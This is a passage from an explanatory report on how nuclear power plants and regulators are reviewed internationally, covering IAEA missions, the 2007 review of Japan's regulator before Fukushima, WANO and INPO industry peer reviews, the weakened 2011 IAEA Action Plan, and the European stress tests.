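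The team looks at the laws behind the regulator, its independence, staffing and management, and how it licenses plants, inspects them and enforces its rules. The team gives its findings the same three labels as OSART does, but addresses some of them to the government, since a regulator can't change the law or set its own budget. In South Korea, for example, an IRRS team recommended that the government revise its national safety policy to include everything the IAEA's standards require, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA assesses Korea's nuclear safety regulations*.

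The mission to Jordan that ended in November 2026 had 12 experts from 12 countries and three IAEA staff. World Nuclear News listed seven areas of good performance, including outreach to children about radiation, and four areas for improvement, including record-keeping and the consistency of the regulator's core work. IRRS follow-up visits tend to come later than OSART follow-ups. Belgium hosted an IRRS mission in 2023 and the follow-up in March 2026 (Energy Jobline, *IAEA Mission Recognizes Belgium's Continued Commitment to Strengthen Nuclear and Radiation Safety*, 2026).

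In their national reports for the 2026 review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments were also supposed to cover what they had done about the findings of peer review missions.

### Do hosts act on the findings?

The IAEA studied 35 OSART follow-up visits made between 2012 and 2018 and reported that over 95% of the original findings were either resolved or progressing satisfactorily. Across 93 follow-ups from 2001 to 2018, the figure was over 97%.

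These figures are high for voluntary advice. They are good evidence that plants take the missions they host seriously, but there are several reasons not to conclude more than that.

The IAEA was assessing its own service. Its staff lead the follow-up teams, and it uses the results to encourage more governments to invite missions. "Satisfactory progress" is also a generous category. At Mihama 3, the SALTO team expected the plant to complete "most of the remaining items" in a reasonable time. If the OSART analysis treated such items the same way, a plant could count towards the 95% with work still unfinished two and a half years later.

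Hosts choose whether to take part in a mission and, later, in its follow-up. By October 2021 the IAEA had carried out 211 OSART missions but only 152 follow-ups. Some of the missing follow-ups are explained by timing, because follow-ups only became standard in 1989 and the latest missions were too recent to have had one. But a plant that has ignored a mission's findings has little reason to invite the team back, and if it doesn't, those findings never enter the statistics.

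Most importantly, resolving a finding does not necessarily lower the risk of an accident. The IAEA acknowledged in its summary for 2016–2018 that findings "varied considerably in scope and significance". Replacing missing labels and retraining every control room crew each count as one resolved finding. A plant could resolve all of its findings and still be exposed to a flood that nobody asked the team to consider.

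### Which countries rarely invite a team

The IAEA conducts six to eight OSART missions a year. At seven a year, revisiting the 118 plants that had hosted one by October 2021 would take about 17 years, so even a country eager for missions can't expect them often. The agency's brochure lists missions by country up to 2020–2021, and its totals include visits to plants before start-up and some expert missions.

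| Country | Missions | Latest in the IAEA's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France | 32 | 2021 |
| Ukraine | 14 | 2009 |
| China | 13 | 2019 |
| Russia | 11 | 2019 |
| United States | 9 | 2019 |
| Sweden | 7 | 2010 |
| Japan | 6 | 2015 |
| South Korea | 6 | 2007 |
| South Africa | 4 | 2011 |
| India | 1 | 2012 |
| Argentina | 1 | 1997 |

India has more than 20 reactors but had hosted only one mission. The United States has the world's largest fleet but had hosted fewer than a third as many missions as France. American plants also review one another through INPO, so they get outside review apart from IAEA missions. Argentina has only a few reactors, but by 2021 it had gone more than 20 years without a mission.

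Some of these gaps have since closed. Russia hosted a team at Novovoronezh in January 2025, and the 2026 visit to Shin Kori 2 came 19 years after South Korea's previous entry in the list. The list leaves out the last five years, so other gaps may have closed too.

Countries new to nuclear power seem fairly willing to invite missions. Belarus and the United Arab Emirates each hosted one before starting up their first plants. Bangladesh did not answer other countries' questions in the 2026 Convention review, but it had asked for a mission to Rooppur the previous August. That team called for better fire prevention and closer supervision of plant operations. A government may find a private visit by engineers easier to handle than written questions from almost a hundred countries, and the visit also provides practical help.

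### The 2007 mission to Japan

In June 2007, less than four years before the Fukushima accident, ten senior regulators from nine countries spent six days reviewing Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA. André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, led the team. At Japan's request, the review covered nuclear power plants but left out radiation protection.

NISA was part of the economy ministry, METI, and attached to the ministry's energy agency, which promoted nuclear power. The IAEA's requirements call for a regulator to be "effectively independent" of any such body. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) concluded that NISA met this requirement. One reason it gave was that the law required the minister to put safety first if it conflicted with promotion.

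The team listed 17 good practices, 10 recommendations and 18 suggestions. It praised Japan for continually updating its laws after incidents, and NISA for its relations with the industry and the public. The findings that look most important in hindsight were these:

| Subject | What the team observed | What it asked for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independence | NISA was "effectively independent" of the energy agency | Suggestion: reflect this more clearly in law |
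| Who does what | The duties of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that checked its work, seemed "intertwined" | Recommendation: clarify their roles, especially in writing safety guides |
| Inspections | The law allowed inspections only at set times | Recommendation: let inspectors inspect at any time |
| Foreign experience | Events at plants abroad had usually led to no action in Japan | Recommendation: make sure operators learn from them |
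| Severe accidents | No legal rules covered accidents beyond the design basis, and operators' precautions were voluntary | Suggestion: continue to develop a systematic approach |

Japan did little about at least two of these points. According to Yamaguchi's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016), Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who helped a later IRRS team, said the 2007 mission had raised the inspection problem but Japan never acted on it. The Japan Times' *Risk of tsunami underestimated* (2011) reported that in June 2011 people were still concerned that the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission were unclear.

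Japan does not seem to have hosted a follow-up visit before the accident, though one would have shown how little had changed. The IAEA's report on its June 2011 mission to Japan still listed a "Follow-up IRRS Mission" among the agency's services.

Japan still accepted some visits by foreign experts. In July 2007, an earthquake struck the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant less than three weeks after the IRRS team had toured it, and NISA later asked the IAEA for help. The second of the resulting missions, in early 2008, confirmed no significant damage to the parts important to safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Follow-up IAEA mission publishes findings* (2008). Those visits may have been easier to accept because engineers can inspect a damaged plant without questioning how the ministry is organised.

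### Was the mission too weak, or did it miss the point?

The 2007 mission found NISA independent enough and suggested only minor changes to the law. After the accident, some people remembered the mission as a warning that Japan had ignored. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) is too generous to the mission in reporting that the IAEA gave Japan the same advice about an independent regulator in 2007 as it did after the accident.

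Later inquiries contradicted that finding. Japan's parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO, Fukushima's operator, amounted to "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The commission also found that regulators knew plants needed structural reinforcement to meet new guidelines but left it to the operator to act, according to Scientific American. The IAEA was less critical of its own mission. Its *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety*, an annex to its report on the accident, notes that the 2007 team had commended Japan for updating its framework.

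Inspections are the main evidence for the argument that the 2007 mission saw the problems but lacked the power to fix them. The team identified a real weakness in inspections and asked for the right change, but was ignored. In January 2016 another IRRS team found the same weakness. Its leader, Philippe Jamet, who had given the IAEA's closing remarks at the 2007 mission, said inspectors should be able to go where they want at any time.

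But if Japan had carried out the whole 2007 list, Fukushima would probably still have flooded. The height of the plant's defences came from calculations, and inspectors free to enter at any hour would not have discovered an error in those by walking around. The Japanese government's inquiry traced the warnings in *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*. In 2002 an official earthquake research body said that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. Seismologists were divided, and in 2006 the government's disaster council left this type of earthquake out of its planning. TEPCO estimated a chance of around one in 10,000 per year that a tsunami would be higher than the plant was designed for, and concluded that the risk was not high. An IRRS team compares a regulator's rules and procedures with IAEA standards,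 so it had no particular reason to come across this dispute.

The 2007 team's handling of severe accidents is the strongest evidence that it missed what mattered. Compulsory preparations for losing all power might have limited the damage even with the seawalls as they were. The team noticed that Japan had no legal rules for accidents beyond the design basis, but it responded with a suggestion, not a recommendation, and asked NISA only to "continue to develop" its approach. In another chapter, it contradicted this finding by concluding that Japan's rules "cover all aspects of the safety for nuclear power plants".

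The team also had evidence about NISA's independence but interpreted it differently from the later parliamentary commission. Some NISA staff spent their careers moving between departments of METI, the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The team treated this as a possible loss of expertise and didn't discuss whether such officials would be reluctant to challenge the ministry's policy. It also had the impression that NISA tended to "direct and overrule" operators instead of listening to them, and it suggested building more trust. The commission found nearly the opposite problem, that NISA deferred too much to operators.

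Some of this is hindsight, and six days is very little time to learn how power works in another country's ministry. The review's format made it harder. In the 2007 report, the IAEA described IRRS as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from one another. The team relied heavily on NISA's self-assessment and presentations, and NISA commented on the draft before the team left Tokyo. This approach works well for weaknesses that a regulator already knows about and wants help with. But a regulator that is too close to the industry, or shares its belief that a severe accident won't happen, has no reason to bring up either problem, so the approach works badly in those cases.

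Inspections therefore failed to improve because the 2007 recommendations had no legal force, but the team's omissions matter more in explaining the accident itself. The team made no recommendation about severe accidents, so a legal duty to follow its recommendations would not have covered them. This weakens the case for making missions compulsory, as some governments proposed after 2011, unless the reviews also became more thorough.

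Japan's later record also suggests that countries sometimes act on recommendations without being forced to. The 2016 recommendation on inspections was as voluntary as the one in 2007, but by then the accident had discredited NISA and Japan had replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The new regulator redesigned its inspection system to secure inspectors' access to plants and sent inspectors to its American counterpart, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's forum. In January 2020 a follow-up team found that Japan had made "considerable headway", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*. Japan hosted another IRRS mission in January and February 2026. The IAEA sent its report on 6 May, and it was on the regulator's website a week later, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from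 IAEA* (2026).

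## WANO: plant operators reviewing one another

Plant operators review one another through their own association, WANO. Every member has to host reviews, and only WANO and the company under review see the reports. OSART missions, by contrast, come by invitation, and their reports usually become public.

### Why operators founded it

Before Chernobyl, Soviet and Western operators had little contact. The accident made companies realise that a badly run plant in another country could damage their own business. Executives met in Paris in October 1987, and a steering committee under Lord Marshall, a British electricity executive, planned an association. Operators founded WANO in Moscow in May 1989, and 144 companies signed its charter. Membership is voluntary, but Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, told Nuclear Engineering International in 2016 that every company with a commercial reactor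 had joined.

WANO's regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo work with its members, and an office in London oversees the centres. Dalton (2026) reports in *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends* that WANO was preparing to open a fifth centre in Shanghai.

Besides reviewing plants, WANO circulates reports on events, collects performance indicators and gives practical support. Members write up what went wrong at their plants so that others can avoid it. In 1998 they were sending in about 150 reports a year, and a WANO official told Nuclear Engineering International that paperwork was overwhelming most of the engineers who had to use the reports. That August WANO began a separate series on the most important events, with recommendations that its reviewers now follow up at each plant. For practical support, a small team of experts from other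 companies visits a plant, typically for about a week, to help with a problem the plant itself has identified.

### A plant review, step by step

Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, took part in his first WANO review in 2013 and described the process in Nuclear Engineering International. About six months before the review, the plant sends the team its layout, procedures, performance figures and self-assessment. The team leader must have reached the level of plant manager. Up to 25 reviewers take part, most of them department heads or shift managers from other companies, and WANO tries to include someone from each regional centre. They compare the plant with WANO's "performance objectives and criteria", which Kovynev likened to a description of an ideal nuclear station, so a plant that obeys every national rule can still receive a long list of shortcomings.

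The team spends at least ten long working days on site. It works much as an OSART team does, mainly by watching people on the job, including control room crews in a simulator. According to *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003), the team asks "so what?" about each observation. The ones that matter become "areas for improvement", each with supporting facts, possible consequences and a likely cause. Before leaving, the team agrees on the facts with the plant's managers and presents the main problems to the company's chief executive. A smaller team usually returns two years later.

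WANO started with eight pilot reviews, the first at Hungary's Paks plant in February 1992. Hosting was voluntary then, and WANO expected to have reviewed nearly 40% of its members' sites by the end of 1998. By February 2010 every commercial plant in the world had hosted a review. Members must now host reviews, and after Fukushima WANO shortened the interval between them from six years to four. OSART teams return to plants far less often. WANO also reviews new reactors before they first start up and again two years after they connect to the grid.

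Wahlström and colleagues studied WANO's documents and talked with its staff. They noted that the same findings kept recurring in reviews, a problem to which the staff had no clear answer. They suggested that some findings were too abstract to act on, that others reflected dilemmas with no good solution, and that managers were too busy with urgent work.

They also pointed out that reviewers don't work from an explicit model of what makes a plant safe. Reviewers rely on their own experience, which helps them recognise a sloppy shift handover because they have seen one at their own plants. But that experience is less useful for hazards that none of them has faced.

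### How INPO puts pressure on chief executives

WANO modelled its reviews on those of INPO, the American nuclear industry's safety body. In 1979 the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and American operators founded INPO two months later. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the US Oil Spill Commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, describes INPO's methods in detail because the commission was considering them as a model for oil drilling.

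In 2010 INPO covered 104 reactors at 66 sites belonging to 26 companies, and it inspected each site every two years. About a third of an inspection team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they were inspecting. Its budget was $99 million.

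After an inspection, INPO gives the site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Each November, its president meets privately with the chief executives of all the companies and shows them every site's grade. About 40% of sites get a 1 and most of the others a 2. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it to the others at the meeting. A 5 triggers a shutdown, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO names and congratulates only the plants with a 1.

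Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, calls this "communitarian regulation". The title comes from Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told other chief executives that each licence holder was a hostage of every other. The United States has other ways to make electricity, so after another serious accident the public might have demanded the closure of every reactor. Each company therefore had a reason to care about the worst-run plant in the country, even if a competitor owned it.

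The private meeting gives them a way to act on that concern. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes an executive who told Rees how INPO's president went through the slides from the best plants to the worst. The men with top grades smiled proudly, while those at the bottom grew uneasy. The executive called this "management by embarrassment". It works on people who have spent their careers competing to reach the top and who can order repairs or replace a plant manager when they get home. Another executive told Claims Journal (2010) that "you call him back immediately" when INPO's chief calls.

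Poor grades also cost money. American owners insure their plants against damage through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which charges lower premiums for sites with top grades. The insurer may look at the grades in INPO's office but gets no copies. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight. No company had tried to leave, but the Oil Spill Commission expected that if one did, the insurer's board would soon discuss cancelling that company's cover.

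INPO can't legally close a plant, but the federal regulator, the NRC, can. The two meet four times a year, and INPO notifies the NRC if it finds serious problems at a particular plant. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported pervasive problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. Further inspections, letters and meetings with executives of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems, and the NRC then ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan to restart it, a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned the plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

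Peach Bottom, which observers often cite as proof of INPO's power, is at least as good an example of the limits of peer pressure. The company resisted its peers until the regulator had taken away its income from the plant. The Oil Spill Commission likewise concluded that self-policing can supplement government regulation but not replace it. It cited a voluntary programme under which the US securities regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks from 2004. The regulator's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

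The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. According to Taylor and Wolak, INPO's founders originally wanted outsiders on its board but chose industry executives because they thought companies would not accept outsiders' authority.

### What WANO can and can't do

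WANO copied INPO's inspections but could not copy everything that makes companies respond to them.

| Lever | INPO (around 2010) | WANO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review of each plant | Every two years | Every four years, with a follow-up after two |
| Chief executive hears the findings in person | Yes | Yes |
| Numerical grade | Yes, from 1 to 5 | Yes, since the reforms after Fukushima |
| Who learns the grade | The chief executives of all member companies, and the insurer | The company's own chief executive |
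| Insurance | Better grades lower the premium | No single insurer covers the membership |
| Regulator | INPO reports serious problems to the NRC | WANO gives third parties no information about reviews |

The biggest difference is probably that other companies don't see a plant's rating, which makes a poor one much easier to tolerate. WANO's own account in Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) describes the rating as confidential feedback that tells a company how its plant compares with the rest of the world's. It doesn't mention a meeting at which chief executives see one another's results.

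The fear of suffering for another company's accident also varies more between countries than it did between American utilities. After Fukushima, Japan's reactors stood idle and Germany decided to give up nuclear power, but other countries kept building. An operator whose government is committed to nuclear power has less to fear from an accident abroad, and so less reason to confront a foreign colleague about a badly run plant.

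### What WANO changed after Fukushima

In April 2011 WANO set up a commission to examine what the Fukushima accident meant for the association. Tom Mitchell of Ontario Power Generation chaired it, and its 14 members all came from operators and industry bodies or had once led them. According to *Post-Fukushima WANO*, a presentation by WANO's managing director, George Felgate (2012), the commission recommended that WANO widen its scope, plan a worldwide response to emergencies, become more credible and visible, and make its own work more consistent. WANO's members approved the recommendations unanimously that October.

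The most serious gap was in scope, because WANO had concentrated more on preventing accidents than on coping with them. It now covers emergency preparedness, severe accidents and the storage of used fuel at the plant. It also reviews company headquarters every six years, since executives there decide how much a plant can spend and whom it can hire. Every member had hosted a corporate review by 2018.

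WANO made a smaller change on design, which had been outside its remit. Reviewers now consider high-level design information and check that a plant properly looks after the features its safety depends on. WANO stresses that reviewers don't evaluate the design itself or recommend changes to it.

Felgate ended his presentation with questions for his audience, including "Did WANO fail?" His slides suggest that it did in part. They list earlier warnings from nature, including the 1999 flood at the Blayais plant in France and the 2004 tsunami at Madras in India, and he wrote that the industry had "not embraced the full value of operating experience". Operators had a system for telling one another about such events, but too few seem to have asked what a similar flood would do to their own plant.

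Prozesky said in 2016 that WANO would have a "better chance now" of picking up problems like those at Fukushima. That seems right for the later stages of the accident, because a team today would ask how staff would cope without power or instruments. It is doubtful that a team would pick up the problem with the seawall, because that was a design mistake.

### Does secrecy buy candour?

Like the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, WANO defends confidentiality by arguing that people speak more freely in private. Prozesky added that the public doesn't need WANO's reports because national regulators enforce the minimum standards, while WANO looks for ways to exceed them.

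INPO's history gives this some support. At first it sent its evaluations to the whole industry, hoping to shame the worst performers. Rees read dozens of them and found the wording so restrained that he concluded the inspectors were "pulling their punches" because chief executives worried about the risks of such reports. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner. The reports became frank, and INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, said that discussions became more candid. Every chief executive sees INPO's grades, which are also blunt.

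Wahlström and colleagues similarly compared WANO's reports with those of the IAEA, which are often public and "quite diplomatic" as a result. But they also found that WANO's team leaders had the job of polishing blunt statements, so reviewers evidently wish to avoid offending their hosts even when their reports are secret.

Because WANO discloses little about its reviews, outsiders cannot check whether they are any good. Zhou and colleagues noted that this limited disclosure makes it hard for researchers to connect WANO's work with what happens at plants. Prozesky's division of labour also assumes that the regulator is doing its job. Japan's regulator was failing to do so before 2011, and a reader of the WANO reports might have been the only outsider able to notice.

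TEPCO, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, wrote in June 2012 that it had actively sought outside views before the accident, including through WANO and IAEA reviews. Every commercial plant had hosted a WANO review by early 2010, so Fukushima Daiichi must have had at least one. WANO keeps its reports private, so the public can't tell whether the reviewers missed the plant's weaknesses or TEPCO ignored their advice.

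TEPCO later explained why it had held back. In October 2012 it acknowledged a "latent fear" that it would have to shut plants down until it had put severe accident measures in place, according to DW's *Fukushima report faults TEPCO* (2012). It had also worried about alarming nearby residents. A confidential review should have been a safe place to discuss such fears, but WANO's reviews did not yet cover severe accidents, so there is no particular reason to think the subject came up.

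Confidentiality does even less to help WANO learn about events and circulate their lessons when managers want to hide those events from their own company. In February 2012 the Kori 1 reactor in South Korea, which was shut down for refuelling, lost all its alternating-current power for 12 minutes and its cooling for 19. Felgate reported that the station manager concealed this from the regulator and company headquarters.

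WANO could reasonably follow INPO and tell the national regulator about serious problems, while keeping the reports from the public. It could also publish its ratings after some years, so that researchers could check whether low-rated plants later had more trouble. Staff might become a little more guarded, and operators in countries with hostile regulators would probably object most.

### What the indicators show

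WANO has collected performance indicators since the early 1990s and now follows around 60 of them. Some, such as the maintenance backlog, are meant to give early warning. Plants used to get most of their feedback from the reviews every four years, and a plant can decline a good deal in that time. Dalton reported that by the end of 2025 WANO was also assessing more than 400 reactors every quarter, with AI tools that use data from 35 years of reviews to predict which plants are getting worse.

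Prozesky said in 2016 that the indicators had improved steadily since WANO was founded and that most of the industry's performance had reached WANO's goals. The World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* reports that the world's reactors produced 83.7% of their maximum possible output in 2025, up from 82.9% in 2024. This figure mainly measures reliability and is weak evidence about rare accidents.

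The American figures cover more aspects of safety. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, Ellis testified in 2010 that automatic shutdowns at the average reactor had fallen from about seven a year in the 1980s to none, while workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six. Output had risen from 63% of the maximum to 91%. INPO may be responsible for much of this improvement, but mergers and competitive electricity markets also gave owners reasons to run their plants better.

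### The war in Ukraine and the Moscow centre

WANO assigns members to its centres mostly by geography, so Ukraine's operator, Energoatom, belonged to the Moscow centre from the start. The company's head, Yury Nedashkovsky, sat on the post-Fukushima commission with Vladimir Asmolov of Russia's Rosenergoatom.

Energoatom was already moving from WANO's Moscow centre to its Paris centre before the full-scale invasion. In 2017 the two centres jointly reviewed its Rovno plant, the first time two centres had done so. In 2019 the company agreed that Paris would carry out all its reviews from 2022, according to World Nuclear News' *Energoatom to join WANO's Paris Centre from 2022*. On 31 March 2022, five weeks after the invasion began, WANO's board transferred the company and all its plants to Paris, according to Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris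 Center* (2022). The closed Chernobyl plant, whose accident had led to WANO's creation, followed in July, according to Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022). The Ukrainian outlet Espreso reported that the final reason was the Moscow centre's failure to condemn Russia's actions.

The Moscow centre was still one of WANO's four centres in February 2026. Closing it would have made it harder to keep reviewing Russian reactors, which would be just as dangerous if the reviews stopped. But operators who host a review disclose their plant's layout and give a frank account of its weaknesses, and Ukraine could hardly keep giving that information to a centre in Moscow.

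## The response to Fukushima: the IAEA Action Plan and the European stress tests

International review did not prevent the Fukushima accident. The tsunami was larger than the plant was designed to withstand, and it cut off almost all of the plant's power. TEPCO and the Japanese authorities had not acted on warnings of such a wave, and the 2007 review of Japan's regulator did not lead them to do so.

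Within months of the accident, the IAEA drew up an Action Plan for all its member states, and the European Union began "stress tests" of every nuclear plant on its territory. Both depended on governments agreeing to take part, but the European reviewers examined individual plants in much more detail.

### Amano's proposal for random reviews

Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Director General, opened a ministerial conference in Vienna on 20 June 2011 with a proposal for regular outside reviews of nuclear plants. Every country would first assess, within 12 to 18 months, how its own plants would cope with extreme natural hazards. IAEA teams would then review plants chosen at random, for example one in ten worldwide over three years. In his published speech, Amano argued that operators would have more reason to improve if they knew any plant could be chosen. Governments would consent in advance to a review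 of any of their plants, so no treaty would need amending. All member states would see the reports, and teams would return to check on the recommendations.

Reviewing one reactor in ten over three years would have meant about 44 reviews, roughly twice the usual rate of OSART missions, though one visit can cover several reactors. Operators would have hosted these reviews in addition to WANO's, according to World Nuclear News' *Cooperation for the post-Fukushima era*. Each reactor would have been reviewed about once in 30 years, which would have put only mild pressure on its operator. The larger benefit would have been that governments could no longer choose which plants were reviewed.

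In its report on the conference, the IAEA (2011) recorded "broad support" for Amano's proposals. Many delegates wanted them to form the core of the Action Plan that ministers had asked him to draft. By the time the agency issued that report, on 5 September, the draft no longer included random selection.

### How the wording changed

Reuters obtained three drafts of the Action Plan during August. *UN atom body wants wider nuclear safety checks*, by Fredrik Dahl, describes the first. A later Reuters story (2011) and *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* (Reuters, 2011) show what the IAEA changed after governments commented.

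| Version | Reviews of plants |
| --- | --- |
| Amano's speech, 20 June | One plant in ten over three years, chosen at random, with consent given in advance |
| First draft, August | 10% of the world's reactors over three years |
| Second draft, August | No percentage and no random selection; each nuclear country would host at least one OSART mission within three years, and countries would "commit to periodically invite peer reviews" |
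| Third draft, 29 August | Each country would host that mission "voluntarily"; countries "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" peer reviews |
| Final plan, September | Countries still "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" peer reviews |

Governments removed a promise to invite review teams. Even Amano's version required each government's prior consent, and under the second draft a team would still have come only by invitation. Energy Daily therefore overstated the change when it reported that the earlier drafts would have made review visits mandatory.

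The United States, India, China and Pakistan led the resistance, diplomats told Reuters. The American ambassador, Glyn Davies, told the IAEA's board that countries should first finish assessing their own plants and act on the results. That argument was stronger for the United States, where INPO inspected every site every two years, than for India, which had never hosted an OSART mission. Germany, France, Switzerland, Singapore, Canada and Denmark were disappointed that the plan did not go further, according to Dahl. Some critics called the plan "timid" and "a step backwards", Industrial Info Resources reported.

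The countries that wanted a stronger plan accepted this one anyway. The board adopted it by consensus on 13 September, and the General Conference endorsed it unanimously on 22 September (IAEA (2011)). Consensus and the passage of time both helped the countries that wanted less. The others had to choose between a weak plan and none, and one Western diplomat told Reuters, less than six months after the accident, that governments were becoming less willing to act as memories of it faded.

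The critics' loss is easy to exaggerate, because OSART teams do not judge a plant's design. Even a random visit to Fukushima Daiichi in 2010 would probably have left the seawall as it was. But the change of wording seems to have affected which countries hosted a team. Under the second draft, every nuclear country would have hosted an OSART mission by about 2014. According to the IAEA's list, South Korea, Ukraine, Sweden and Argentina hosted none between 2012 and 2014. India, which had resisted stronger wording, hosted its first in 2012.

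### What the plan had delivered by 2015

The Action Plan covered 12 areas, including safety assessments, peer reviews, emergency preparedness, regulators and international law. The IAEA reported on progress each year and closed the plan in September 2015. According to *Post-Fukushima Action Plan Has Delivered Concrete Results, Says IAEA* (Kraev, 2015), the IAEA concluded in its final report that the plan had already made nuclear facilities safer. Progress can be judged more specifically against Amano's requests of June 2011.

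| What Amano asked for | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| A review of the relevant safety standards within 12 months | The IAEA revised five sets of Requirements; the new design requirements came out in 2016 |
| National assessments of every plant within 12–18 months | The EU, Switzerland and Ukraine carried them out together; Russia used its own method |
| Random reviews of one plant in ten | Governments rejected them |
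| A new review of Japan's regulator in 2012 | It took place in January 2016 |
| Improvements to the INES scale | The IAEA published new guidance on using it in 2014 |

By June 2011 the IAEA had also started developing a common risk assessment method for all countries. Its full report on the Fukushima accident, published in 2015, is probably the most useful product of these years, because it set out publicly how people in a well-equipped country had come to share a mistaken belief.

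Most of these results are documents and meetings, which the IAEA's secretariat can produce by itself. Work that depended on governments is harder to assess. The UK government (2013), for example, published a table showing its progress on each item of the plan and noted that Britain supplied experts for about four IRRS missions a year. But the plan only encouraged countries to host reviews, so a country that hosted none would not have breached it. The IAEA was also judging its own programme when it claimed that plants had become safer.

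### How the European stress tests worked

On 24–25 March 2011, two weeks after the tsunami, the EU's heads of government asked for a review of every nuclear plant in the EU. They assigned it to the European Commission and the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), which consists of senior national officials. The Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA) drafted a specification in April, and the Commission and ENSREG agreed on the final version on 24 May.

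According to ENSREG's *Peer review report* (2012), a stress test was "a targeted reassessment of the safety margins" of a plant. It covered extreme natural events, the loss of safety functions and the management of a severe accident.

The plant's operator did the first calculations between June and October 2011. For flooding, it had to start at the plant's design flood level, raise the water in steps and record what failed at each step. The aim was to find any cliff edge and propose ways to move it to a higher water level. At Fukushima Daiichi, such an exercise would have drawn attention to the level at which the pumps and diesel generators flooded.

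For the second topic, the operator assumed that the plant had lost its outside power, then its backup generators, then its access to cooling water, and finally power and cooling water together. It worked out how long staff would have in each case before the fuel was damaged. It had to do this whatever the cause and however unlikely the event. This was the method's best feature, because it kept operators from dismissing a danger as unlikely, as TEPCO had done with large tsunamis. The third topic covered how long staff would then have before the reactor vessel and the containment failed, and what equipment they would have left.

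National regulators checked the operators' work, added demands of their own and submitted reports by the end of December. More than 70 reviewers from 24 European countries then read the 17 national reports and sent over 2,000 written questions. In February 2012 they spent two weeks in Luxembourg, where each country presented its findings on each topic to a separate team. No reviewer examined their own country. Philippe Jamet, the French regulator who had been on the 2007 mission to Japan, chaired the board in charge of the review. The board also had a member from Austria, which has no nuclear power.

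In March, a team of eight visited each country for three or four days and inspected a plant that the team had chosen. The national regulator could comment on the draft report, but the team decided the final wording. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, by contrast, the country under review has to agree to the text.

The visits were short and limited in scope. In Germany, the reviewers chose Grafenrheinfeld, where they looked at emergency arrangements and particular equipment but did not evaluate the plant as a whole, according to the German Environment Ministry's *Review of European nuclear power plants to be continued*. The EU's energy commissioner, Günther Oettinger, thought there had been too few visits and got ENSREG to agree to more (AFP's *Brussels unhappy with Europe nuclear stress tests* (2012)). That autumn, teams visited eight more plants, including Temelín in the Czech Republic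 and Fessenheim in France, according to NS Energy. In all, reviewers visited 23 of the EU's 58 sites with operating reactors.

### What the reviewers found

The tests covered 165 reactors, of which 145 were in the EU, 15 in Ukraine and 5 in Switzerland. National regulators concluded that none needed to close for technical reasons. The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) stated that the Commission had no power to make that judgement itself. It reported that the tests had identified hundreds of improvements and that practically all plants needed some. The Commission's summary of results, reprinted in EUbusiness' *Nuclear stress tests* (2012), gives the number of EU reactors that fell short on each point.

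| International standard or best practice | Reactors falling short (of 145) |
| --- | --- |
| Store emergency equipment where a disaster would not destroy it | 81 |
| Have severe accident guidelines for every state of the plant, including shutdown | 79 |
| Base flood protection on a 10,000-year time frame | 62 |
| Base earthquake protection on a 10,000-year time frame | 54 |
| Have hydrogen protection that works without power or staff | 40 |
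| Have filtered vents to relieve pressure in the containment | 32 |
| Have a backup emergency control room | 24 |
| Give staff more than an hour to act after a total loss of power | 5 |

ENSREG had found no sign that any of these plants broke the terms of its licence. Both findings can be true, because a licence may rest on an old estimate of the hazard. The Commission's most damaging finding was that, in many instances, plants still lacked safety measures that governments had agreed on after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Europe had known about some of these weaknesses for decades.

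The 10,000-year standard is less reassuring than it sounds. Before the accident, TEPCO estimated the tsunami risk at around one in 10,000 per year, and by that estimate Fukushima Daiichi came close to meeting the standard. If such an estimate is wrong, the plant relies on its margin beyond the design level, which the stress tests were supposed to measure.

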